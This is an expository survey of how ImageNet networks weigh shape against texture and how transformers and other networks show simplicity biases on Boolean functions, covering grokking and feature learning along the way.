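Either the outline or the fur in a photograph of a cat can be enough to identify the animal. Both belong to the cat, so neither is a spurious cue like the background, but other kinds of images can separate them. A pencil sketch, for example, keeps the shape but loses the fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet usually identified these images by texture, while people nearly always identified them by shape.

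### Cue-conflict images

The team started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, such as a patch of elephant skin. These covered 16 categories, including cats, elephants, bottles and clocks. The team used neural style transfer, which repaints one picture with the local patterns of another, to combine pairs of these images into 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin. All four networks in the study had classified every source image correctly, so a network that called the hybrid an elephant had recognised the cat in the original photograph.

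Ten people took the same test. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and they then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

If a network names the shape in 20 of 100 images, the texture in 60 and something else in the other 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

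Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks and people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people, but these pictures look unlike anything in ImageNet, which alone could lower accuracy. The hybrids are closer to ordinary photographs.

### Making texture useless

A network might rely on texture rather than shape because texture is enough for ImageNet. BagNets are ResNets whose features each depend on only a small patch of the image. Even with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images.

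Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A BagNet reached only 10.0% accuracy on this dataset, while a ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images reached 79.0%. This training also raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Because the architecture was unchanged, the team concluded that ImageNet, rather than the network's design, had caused the preference for texture.

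A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet scored 16.4% on the stylised images, while one trained on stylised images scored 82.6% on ordinary ones. The second network probably benefited from starting with ImageNet-pretrained weights, so the gap is weaker evidence than it appears that shape features transfer better.

### How augmentation changes the preference

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the part of ordinary training that most affects texture bias. They mainly suspected data augmentation, which alters training images at random. The standard recipe crops each image to a random region, which can be as small as 8% of the picture. A crop that small often cuts off an object's outline but keeps much of its surface. Replacing random crops with central ones raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5%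 to 28.4%.

The team then added other alterations one after another. The two middle columns below give the share of all cue-conflict images for which the network named the shape or the texture.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
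| + blur and noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| + alterations applied more often | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| + training three times as long | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

The final network classified images by shape more often than by texture, although it was never trained on stylised images. Its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but its accuracy on ImageNet itself fell by more than 5 percentage points.

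The training objective had a smaller effect. Networks first trained to predict an image's rotation had a higher shape bias than networks trained on class labels (32.3% against 21.9% for ResNet-50). SimCLR, which like MoCo learns from altered copies of images, reached 37.0%. But a network trained on class labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the objective. Architecture made little difference in one direct test, where replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention lowered shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%.

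Hermann and colleagues also trained new networks on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. In one set, each image was a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so faster and from less data. So convolutional networks can learn to classify by shape when they are trained on shape labels. These results don't show which cue the networks would rely on if both predicted the label perfectly, as in the dominoes experiments.

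Networks that preferred texture also contained shape information. A linear classifier trained on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape of cue-conflict images 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. Shape accuracy fell through the later layers. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern with birds and backgrounds.

### Problems with the images and the score

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the cue-conflict test. First, style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline along with texture. Second, the texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network that pools evidence from the whole image receives more evidence for the texture class. Third, people answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.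 The team did not repeat the test with written labels, so it is hard to say how much of people's 95.9% shape score comes from the icons.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, checked whether people can recognise both cues when asked to. People identified the shape in 78% of the cue-conflict images but the texture in only 42%. Someone who can't recognise a texture has little choice but to answer with the shape. But the networks tended to choose texture on the same images, and poor textures can't explain that.

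Kim and colleagues also criticise the score because it doesn't measure how often a model recognises either cue. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a model that names them in 80% and 20%. The score can also rise when a model gets worse. When the researchers stored the weights of ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, the networks' shape bias on the cue-conflict images increased while their ImageNet accuracy fell.

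Restricting the answers to 16 categories causes another difficulty. Suppose an image has the shape of a cat, and a network ranks rabbit first and cat second among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Rabbit isn't on the list, so the test counts the answer as cat, and the network gets credit for a shape it did not rank first. Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, the restriction raised the average share of shape answers from 4% to 20%, and of texture answers from 21% to 30%. It raised the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 much less, from about 18% to 22%. The restriction therefore makes these networks look more capable than they are on such images, but it did not create the ResNet-50's preference for texture.

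### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is suppressed, rather than putting cues in conflict. They made copies of 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and suppressed one cue in each copy.

- For global shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
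- For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people also took the test, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives each accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
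|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Training the same architecture with the newer recipe, which uses more augmentation and longer training, more than doubled the share of accuracy kept without local shape, so the weakness is not a fixed property of ResNets. EfficientNet had the same weakness despite heavy augmentation.

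The comparison between 80% and 28% is imperfect because the two treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' image measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling the 6-by-6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter would presumably have reduced the network's performance more.

Shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces. As a control, the team drew these edges onto intact images. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with real shuffling, so the lines account for much of the damage but not all of it. Some of the newer recipe's advantage may come from training on similar edges, since its augmentation pastes rectangles from one image into another. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between augmentations and test images could affect their results.

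The number of classes also matters. Telling a cat from a truck rarely requires texture, but telling apart two dog breeds with the same build might. Even on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape, and 88% of the classes depended more on local shape than on texture.

### Ordinary, medical and satellite images

The same method works on images for which cue-conflict pictures would make little sense. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five datasets each of ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite images, with the same basic augmentation.

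Networks for ordinary photographs lost the most accuracy when shuffling destroyed local shape. Those for medical images depended more on colour, which can be diagnostic in stained tissue or skin, except for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks for satellite images depended on texture more than the others, and also lost a good deal of accuracy without colour. The dependence on texture makes sense for classes such as farmland and residential areas, which have a typical surface pattern but no typical outline.

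These differences appeared among networks with the same architecture, so they come from the data and the task. Starting from ImageNet weights changed them somewhat. It made networks trained on satellite images less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour, in some cases by 20%, and slightly more sensitive to the loss of shape.

### Preference and reliance

The results of Geirhos and colleagues and those of Burgert and colleagues can both be true because conflict tests and suppression tests measure different things. A conflict test measures preference, which is the cue that determines a network's answer when two cues point to different classes, while a suppression test measures reliance, which is how much accuracy the network loses on natural images when a cue is missing.

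A network can favor texture whenever texture and shape conflict, yet not rely on texture to classify ordinary photographs. Suppose a network gives 1 point to the class suggested by the shape and 2 points to the class suggested by the texture, then picks the class with the most points. A cat with elephant skin gets 2 points for elephant and 1 for cat, so the network picks elephant. It follows the texture in every such conflict, which makes its shape bias zero. An ordinary photograph of a cat gets 3 points for cat. Removing the texture leaves 1 point for cat and none for any other class, so the network still classifies the image correctly.

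Other classes can also receive points, and this can make the network rely on texture. If a smoothed image of a cat resembles a fox enough to give the fox class 1.5 points, the network needs the cat's texture to classify the image correctly. How much a network relies on a cue therefore depends on the weight it gives the cue, the other cues available, and the classes it has to tell apart.

The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper is stronger than its evidence. Their experiment shows that a standard ResNet-50 can classify most ordinary photographs with much less texture than usual. This is consistent with the network classifying by texture when texture and shape conflict. Burgert and colleagues also argue against the idea that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture, but Geirhos and colleagues had themselves attributed the bias to the training data.

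Which measure is more useful depends on the expected shift. Reliance on texture is the better guide when a camera will blur fine detail, while preference matters more when familiar surfaces will appear on unfamiliar objects. Preference is also useful for studying inductive bias because it shows which of two redundant features a network weights more heavily.

### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues propose a third approach, which presents each cue by itself. Their dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images. For shape, they chose ten classes with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses, and drew the contours of each object in white on black. For texture, they chose ten classes with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and cheetahs, and rearranged small patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

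An image scores 1/r if the correct class is in place r of the network's full ranking of classes, so first place scores 1, second place ½ and hundredth place 0.01. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. A network can score high on both or low on both.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
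|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, a newer recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, stylised and ordinary images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |

The newer training recipe made the network much better at recognising shapes and somewhat better at recognising textures, but hardly changed its shape bias. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny input changes designed to cause errors, more than tripled shape bias but made the network worse at recognising pure shapes. Across 32 ResNet-50s with different training, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

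Kim and colleagues say that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for low-level texture and still depend on ratios. The first criticism fits measurements showing that the filter leaves half of the texture. The second is weaker, because Burgert and colleagues report each cue separately and every network started from an accuracy of at least 86%, so the division could hide little. Kim and colleagues also found that the suppression measure did not show the expected shift towards shape in networks whose training encouraged reliance on shape.

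That last test depends on Kim and colleagues' expectations about which training methods should increase a preference for shape. They set these in advance and judged each benchmark by whether its results matched. Their own measure passed, but only with carefully chosen classes. With less distinctive classes, none of the four methods expected to favour shape had a statistically significant effect. The shape and texture images also show different classes, so a comparison between the two scores depends partly on how easy those classes are to recognise. The shape images are white contours on black, which look very different from photographs. Convolutional networks ranked the correct class first for 46% of them, far more than for the cue-conflict images, but the unusual style may still affect the results.

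### Whether shape bias predicts robustness

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that a preference for shape makes networks more robust, because noise, rain and snow disturb textures more than outlines. Training on stylised and ordinary images together reduced a standard measure of error on corrupted images from 76.7 to 69.3, although none of the corruptions had appeared in training. The network trained only on stylised images was also more robust to almost every distortion they tested except blur.

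But training on repainted images changes much more than a network's shape bias. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which stylised training improved robustness independently of shape bias, and other work in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted generalisation. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on both stylised and ordinary images, then fine-tuned it on ordinary ImageNet. It beat the standard network slightly on ImageNet (76.7% against 76.1%) and clearly on object detection (75.1 against 70.7). Yet Kim and colleagues measured its shape bias at only 23%, almost the same as an ordinary ResNet-50's. Its shape sensitivity was higher, at 0.68, so it may have improved because it recognised shapes better, without preferring them when shape and texture conflicted.

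Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested shape without setting it against texture. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal or object, such as a wolf, and can be rearranged to form a different one, such as an elephant. The two pictures therefore differ only in how the tiles are arranged. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly, which random guessing among the nine categories would achieve about 1% of the time.

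Among 86 models, this configural shape score varied widely even at similar ImageNet accuracy. A vision transformer trained on class labels scored 24%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images with text, scored 78%. A ResNet-50 scored 17%, and BagNets were close to chance. Stylised and adversarial training greatly increased shape bias but barely changed the score. They seem to reduce networks' use of texture without much improving their ability to combine distant parts of an object. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention to neighbouring patches in the middle layers of DINOv2, a high-scoring transformer, and its score dropped sharply. Blocking attention to neighbouring patches while allowing it to distant ones had little effect.

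The configural score also correlated more strongly than shape bias did with robustness to noise (0.81 versus 0.62) and with reliance on the object rather than the background (0.76 versus 0.32). The models differed in size, data and objective, so better training in general could have raised both the score and the robustness.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) changed the training but kept the architecture fixed. Newborns see blurred images with little colour and can't detect faint contrasts. The researchers based their training schedule on measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. Early training images were blurred, almost grey and without their weaker spatial frequencies, and later ones gradually became normal. All test images were at full quality.

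On a dataset of 1.5 million photographs, this raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the settings. At 0.70 the network was also 2 points more accurate than the ordinary one, but at 0.83 it was about 4 points less accurate. Presenting the same degradations in random order gave a lower shape bias, so the order contributed too. Limited contrast sensitivity accounted for most of the increase, producing a shape bias of 0.73 by itself, compared with 0.41 for blur alone.

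Robustness also improved. Accuracy was about twice that of the ordinary network under severe noise, blur or bad weather, and it rose from 11% to 39% under one strong adversarial attack. Training on degraded images could explain some of this improvement, particularly for blur, but it is a less obvious explanation for noise because the training schedule did not include noise.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether networks with a high shape bias can recognise shapes in other kinds of image. They used scenes whose elements form the outline of an unrelated object. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden object in 8.7% of these images, and one trained on stylised images did so in 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. The most shape-biased network trained with the developmental schedule reached 36.2%. The version most accurate on ordinary photographs reached 16.4%, although its shape bias was also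 far above that of an ordinary network.

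## What transformers and simpler networks infer about unseen Boolean inputs

Researchers disagree about what counts as shape or texture in a photograph, and removing one usually damages the other. Boolean functions avoid these problems. They map a string of bits to a single bit, so for short inputs a researcher can list every function, calculate each one's complexity, and work out exactly which ones fit a training set. The oatmeal example used three bits, which give eight possible inputs and 256 functions.

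### Sensitivity and degree

The sensitivity of a function at one input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped on their own. Average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. Parity, which depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, changes whenever any one bit flips, so three-bit parity has an average sensitivity of 3. The majority of three bits has an average sensitivity of 12/8 = 1.5, because no single flip changes the output for the two inputs whose bits are all equal, and two of the three possible flips change it for each of the other six. A function that copies one bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

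If each bit is +1 or −1, every Boolean function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of its input bits. The function's degree is the number of bits in the largest product.

| Function of three bits | Formula | Average sensitivity | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Parity | x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 |

The two measures are related because the average sensitivity is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by the number of bits in its product. For majority, this is 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. Majority and parity have the same degree, but majority has only a quarter of its squared weight on the three-bit product.

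### A bit that never changes in training

If the second bit is +1 in every training example, the functions x₁ and x₁x₂ agree on all the training data but disagree on every input whose second bit is −1. Any mixture (1 − α)x₁ + αx₁x₂ also fits the training data, so the value of α in a trained network measures its inductive bias.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, proposed that several kinds of network favour the lower-degree function (here, an α near zero). They tested this on functions where some bits select which others determine the output. For example, the output might be x₂x₃ if x₁ is +1 and x₃x₄ if x₁ is −1. If x₂ is fixed at +1 in training, the lower-degree solution replaces x₂x₃ with x₃. It is then wrong on half of the inputs where x₂ is −1, or a quarter of all inputs. Half its mean squared error is ½, which equals the influence of x₂,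 the probability that flipping x₂ changes the correct output. In experiments with 11 bits, the errors of transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, or plain fully connected networks) closely matched the influence of the fixed bit. A third architecture, MLP-Mixer, had a weaker preference for low degree, and its errors matched less closely.

A random-features model, which has a layer of fixed random units and a trained head, shows where such a preference can come from. With d input bits and a suitable activation function, products of k bits are only weakly present in the random features, and their squared strength falls as d⁻ᵏ. Giving such a product the coefficient c therefore takes squared head weights of about c²dᵏ. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights. For the mixture above, the cost is roughly

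(1 − α)²d + α²d²,

which is smallest at α = 1/(d + 1). With 15 bits, α is about 0.06. If both products cost the same, α would be ½, and the model would output 0 whenever the second bit was −1.

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) proved that, for functions that depend on a fixed number of bits, this model approaches the fit with the lowest degree profile as the numbers of features and input bits grow. This fit puts the least squared weight on the highest-degree products, with ties settled at the next degree down. They also proved that some linear networks with small starting weights ignore a bit that never changes. The bit could contribute to the constant part of the output, but training first fits that part with the last layer's bias term, a number added to every output.

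For ordinary transformers, the evidence is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only transformers, in which every position can attend to every other, on 15-bit inputs with certain patterns missing. The learned coefficients were very close to those of the lowest-degree fit.

This fit need not be a Boolean function. Suppose a network learns the majority of three votes from data in which the first two voters never both vote −1. The lowest-degree fit is ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃), which is correct on all the training data. When the first two voters both vote −1, the majority is −1, but the formula gives −1 + 2x₃, which is −3 if the third voter votes −1 and +1 if the third votes +1.

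The same preference for low-degree functions can make it hard to generalise from short problems to long ones. If a network learns the parity of two bits without seeing both equal to −1, the lowest-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3 for the missing input instead of +1. Abbe and colleagues treat the number of −1s in an input as the length of the problem. If training includes only inputs with at most r −1s, some function of degree r or less fits all the data, so a network that favours low degree will not learn the parity of more than r bits.

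They also used the preference to help training, by starting with inputs that had few −1s and gradually adding the rest. An MLP trained this way learned the parity of 30 bits, while the same MLP with ordinary training failed even with 100,000 examples.

### Exceptions to the low-degree preference

The bias towards single bits depends on the activation function. If each random unit squares its input, single bits and products of two bits are about equally strong in the features, so the features don't bias the model towards single bits. ReLU units give a weaker bias than the theorem requires.

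The number of irrelevant bits also matters. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on the parity of four bits with one of them fixed. When the input had only those four bits, the network came close to learning the true four-bit function. When they added a few irrelevant bits, it learned the lower-degree solution instead.

They also tried causal attention, in which each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in GPT models. With 16 bits and no position embeddings, which tell the network where each bit is, the result depended on which bits mattered. For the product of the first two bits with the first one fixed, α averaged 0.55, so the network gave slightly more weight to the higher-degree product. With the second bit fixed instead, α was about zero. Adding position embeddings reduced the first average from 0.55 to 0.17 and left α near zero in the other seven arrangements. MLPs and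 very wide two-layer networks also kept part of the higher-degree solution, and large learning rates could increase that part.

So when most bits are irrelevant, a good first prediction is that an encoder-only transformer will learn a low-degree function, but networks trained by gradient descent don't always do this. A preference for low degree is also not always desirable. If a function applies the same rule in several places, a preference for short descriptions might recover the rule when a preference for low degree does not.

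### Transformers and recurrent networks on parity

Sensitivity is easier to estimate than degree for long inputs, because it only requires flipping bits in a sample of strings. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses sensitivity to compare transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a string one symbol at a time and update a memory. The paper divides average sensitivity by the number of bits, so parity scores 1 and a typical random function scores about ½.

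Random transformers with weights drawn from a wide range mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity. Random LSTMs computed more sensitive functions, though still less sensitive than a typical random function. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, both had low sensitivity and the difference was smaller. When both were trained on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels, the functions they learned became more sensitive during training, but by the time they fitted all the labels, the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

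LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled. When only four of the 40 bits mattered, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.1, transformers generalised well, but LSTMs did little better than chance on new examples despite fitting all 30,000 training examples. Transformers still learned the correct function when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong.

Bhattamishra and colleagues do not claim that low sensitivity explains the second result. Each task may just suit one architecture, since an LSTM can compute full parity by remembering one bit and flipping it at every 1, but needs more memory to pick out four positions. Transformers also overfitted when they had only 1,000 examples, and did not generalise well on 100-bit inputs in which only five bits mattered. The two architectures performed similarly on strings of varying length, and the trained transformers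 did not have consistently lower sensitivity than LSTMs on film reviews.

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues extended the idea beyond Boolean data in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2025). They found that lower sensitivity was associated with greater robustness and flatter minima of the loss, according to the summary in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025). A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

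### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

Transformers can compute parity in principle. Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed one that does, but found that gradient training could not reach such a solution in practice. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the difficulty to the loss landscape around these solutions.

An attention layer takes a weighted average over positions. If the weights are spread over all n positions, each bit contributes only about 1/n of the average, so flipping one barely changes the result. Layer normalisation, which divides the numbers in a layer by their standard deviation, can magnify this small difference. To compute parity, a transformer needs large parameters, strong magnification or both. If the parameters stay the same size, the mean squared magnification must grow at least as fast as √n, apart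 from logarithmic factors.

Strong magnification also magnifies errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights changes the outputs by a mean square of at least about

(average sensitivity)/n.

This holds for outputs of +1 and −1, apart from a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. For parity the bound is 1, which is as large as the error from replacing every output with zero. For majority, average sensitivity grows only as √n, so the bound shrinks towards zero as inputs get longer. For a function that returns the first bit, the bound is 1/n. Weights that compute parity on long strings are therefore surrounded by weights that compute much less sensitive functions.

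The theorem describes the neighbourhood of a solution, not the path training takes, so it does not prove that training must fail. It also concerns long inputs, and Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers could learn full parity on inputs of up to 20 bits.

A newer theory overestimates how hard some Boolean functions are for transformers to learn. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer has some strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The function that copies the first bit has no such strings, so it should be effectively unlearnable, but transformers learned it at practical lengths in the paper's experiments.

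### Training on noisy inputs

A function with low sensitivity tolerates errors in its input. If each bit flips with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p times the average sensitivity. A network trained on clean data should therefore cope well with some noise in later inputs. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case. They computed each label from a clean string, flipped some of the string's bits before training, and tested whether the network had learned the function that applies to clean strings.

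Transformers did well when the label was the majority of three or five relevant bits. At modest noise levels, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But for parity and odd-sized majorities, unlike most functions, the best way to predict the label from a noisy string is to apply the same function that produced it.

A two-bit example shows the difference. Suppose the label is 1 only if both bits are 1 (the AND function), and noise flips each bit 30% of the time. If both noisy bits are 1, the chance that both clean bits were 1 is 0.7² = 49%, so the best guess is 0. The best guess for every other noisy input is also 0. Always answering 0 is wrong for 25% of noisy inputs, while AND is wrong for 25.5%. On clean inputs, AND makes no errors, and the constant answer is still wrong 25% of the time. The constant answer has a sensitivity of 0, compared with 1 for AND. Both the training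 loss and a preference for low sensitivity therefore favor the constant answer over AND, the correct function.

Peters and colleagues show that the best guess from noisy inputs is usually less sensitive than the function itself. For a large number of bits n, a random function has an average sensitivity of n/2, but at 20% noise the best guess has an average sensitivity of about 0.34n. The researchers trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that each depended on a few of ten bits. The transformers predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible, but recovered the clean function only when it was nearly the same as the best guess from noisy inputs.

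Any learner that minimises its error on noisy data would fail in the same way, so these failures alone do not show a simplicity bias. The team therefore constructed a "trap", a function whose error on noisy data was almost equal to that of a much less sensitive alternative. Transformers moved towards the alternative. LSTMs also missed the target, but because they memorised the training data. Transformers could learn the target when the researchers added a loss term that penalised low sensitivity, but only if the strength of the penalty was within a narrow range.

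This is good evidence that the preference for low sensitivity can determine which of two nearly equal solutions a model learns. The preference matters less when noise is rare, because the clean function was usually still the best guess for the noisy data when fewer than about 10% of bits were flipped. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues (2025) on seven-bit inputs showed that even without noise, whether a simplicity bias helps depends on the target function.

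### Transformers and MLPs on noisy parity

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with MLPs on strings of d bits, where the label was the parity of a hidden half of the bits. Some experiments flipped a fraction of the labels, which for parity has the same effect as flipping input bits. If the label depends on four bits and each flips independently 10% of the time, the label is wrong (1 − 0.8⁴)/2 = 29.5% of the time.

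With clean labels and 10,000 training steps, MLPs improved with more data. They reliably learned parity on strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, and up to 22 bits from 80,000. Transformers also learned parity on 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but did worse with more data. Given new examples at every step, they failed on strings longer than 10 bits. The table shows the transformer's accuracy on 18-bit strings. In the last two columns, the number of steps grew with the dataset, so that each example appeared about 320 times.

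| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, scaled steps | Test accuracy, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100 | 100 |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised its data. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it failed to fit the data, but it learned the function perfectly with ten times as many steps. At 8,000 examples, the fixed and scaled numbers of steps are the same, so the gap between 75.7% and 70.5% shows how much results vary between runs. On 22-bit strings, more varied data still slowed learning when the steps were scaled, with training accuracy of 90.4% for 24,000 examples and 77.1% for 240,000.

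When some labels were wrong, transformers lost less accuracy than MLPs, which often memorised the errors. But transformers lost more accuracy as the strings became longer. In another experiment, five short parities each matched the label 60% of the time and a longer one always matched it. With 8,000 examples, neither architecture could reliably use the longer one once it reached 10 bits, except when the short parities were only two bits long. Unlimited new examples helped the MLPs but often made the transformers worse.

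Paren attributes the differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. That fits the results with wrong labels, where memorising and learning parity are alternative ways to fit the data. It fits less well where the transformer never fitted its training data, because that is a failure of optimisation, not a choice between solutions. The models also differed in more than architecture. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs, and were trained with weight decay, dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and a lower learning rate. Weight decay and dropout can themselves discourage memorisation.

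### Grokking, and lazy and rich training

Parity is addition modulo 2. Singh and colleagues' transformers learned addition modulo 113, but generalised long after memorising the training data, a delay called grokking. *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics* (2023) proposed that a network first fits the data through lazy training, in which its features barely change and it behaves like a linear model built on the features it started with. Under this explanation, the network generalises once it moves into rich training, in which its features change substantially.

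A common way to make training lazier is to multiply the network's output by a large number α, so that small changes to the weights are enough to fit the data. With squared error and plain gradient descent, this also makes the steps about α² times as large, so researchers divide the learning rate by α² to compensate. Singh and colleagues point out that this correction doesn't work for AdamW, which already divides each step by the size of recent gradients. Dividing the learning rate by α² makes AdamW's steps too small when α is large, and also weakens weight decay.

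With the correction, networks with larger α took longer to generalise, as the lazy-to-rich explanation predicts, but with a constant learning rate, which kept the early steps about the same size, they generalised sooner. So in this setting the apparent effect of laziness came from the learning rate and weight decay. The features of the training examples also changed continuously, including before the network generalised, so there was no clearly lazy phase. Networks that generalised earlier also compressed their features into fewer dimensions earlier.

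To investigate why the placement of layer normalisation changes the delay, the team also removed differences in the size of the numbers entering the feed-forward block, without letting this affect training. This greatly increased the training loss while the network was memorising, but the effect shrank as the network began to generalise. Memorisation seems to rely on the size of the features as well as their direction, which would explain why normalising the block's input makes networks generalise sooner.

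All the placements in the main comparison led to similar solutions. The network represents each number by sines and cosines, like a position on a circle, and adds numbers by combining angles. Placement affected when the network found such a solution more than the kind of solution it found. These experiments mostly used one-layer transformers, one task and AdamW with a classification loss, so they do not rule out the lazy-to-rich explanation for networks trained with squared error and plain gradient descent.

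### Whether more feature learning means better generalisation

Feature learning can be a great advantage. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with their neural tangent kernels, which keep the starting features fixed. One task was to learn staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term multiplies the previous one by another input bit. After about 1,000 examples, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude lower than the kernels'. On CIFAR-10, however, a network and its kernel did about equally well up to roughly 10,000 examples.

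But the amount of feature learning did not predict how well a network generalised. The team trained networks on true labels and on shuffled labels, which leave nothing general to learn, and measured how far the kernel moved from its starting state. On CIFAR-10, this measure did not distinguish the two. On staircase functions, it rose only for the true labels at first, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference while barely changing the test error. Measures based on the last hidden layer also did not separate true labels from shuffled ones.

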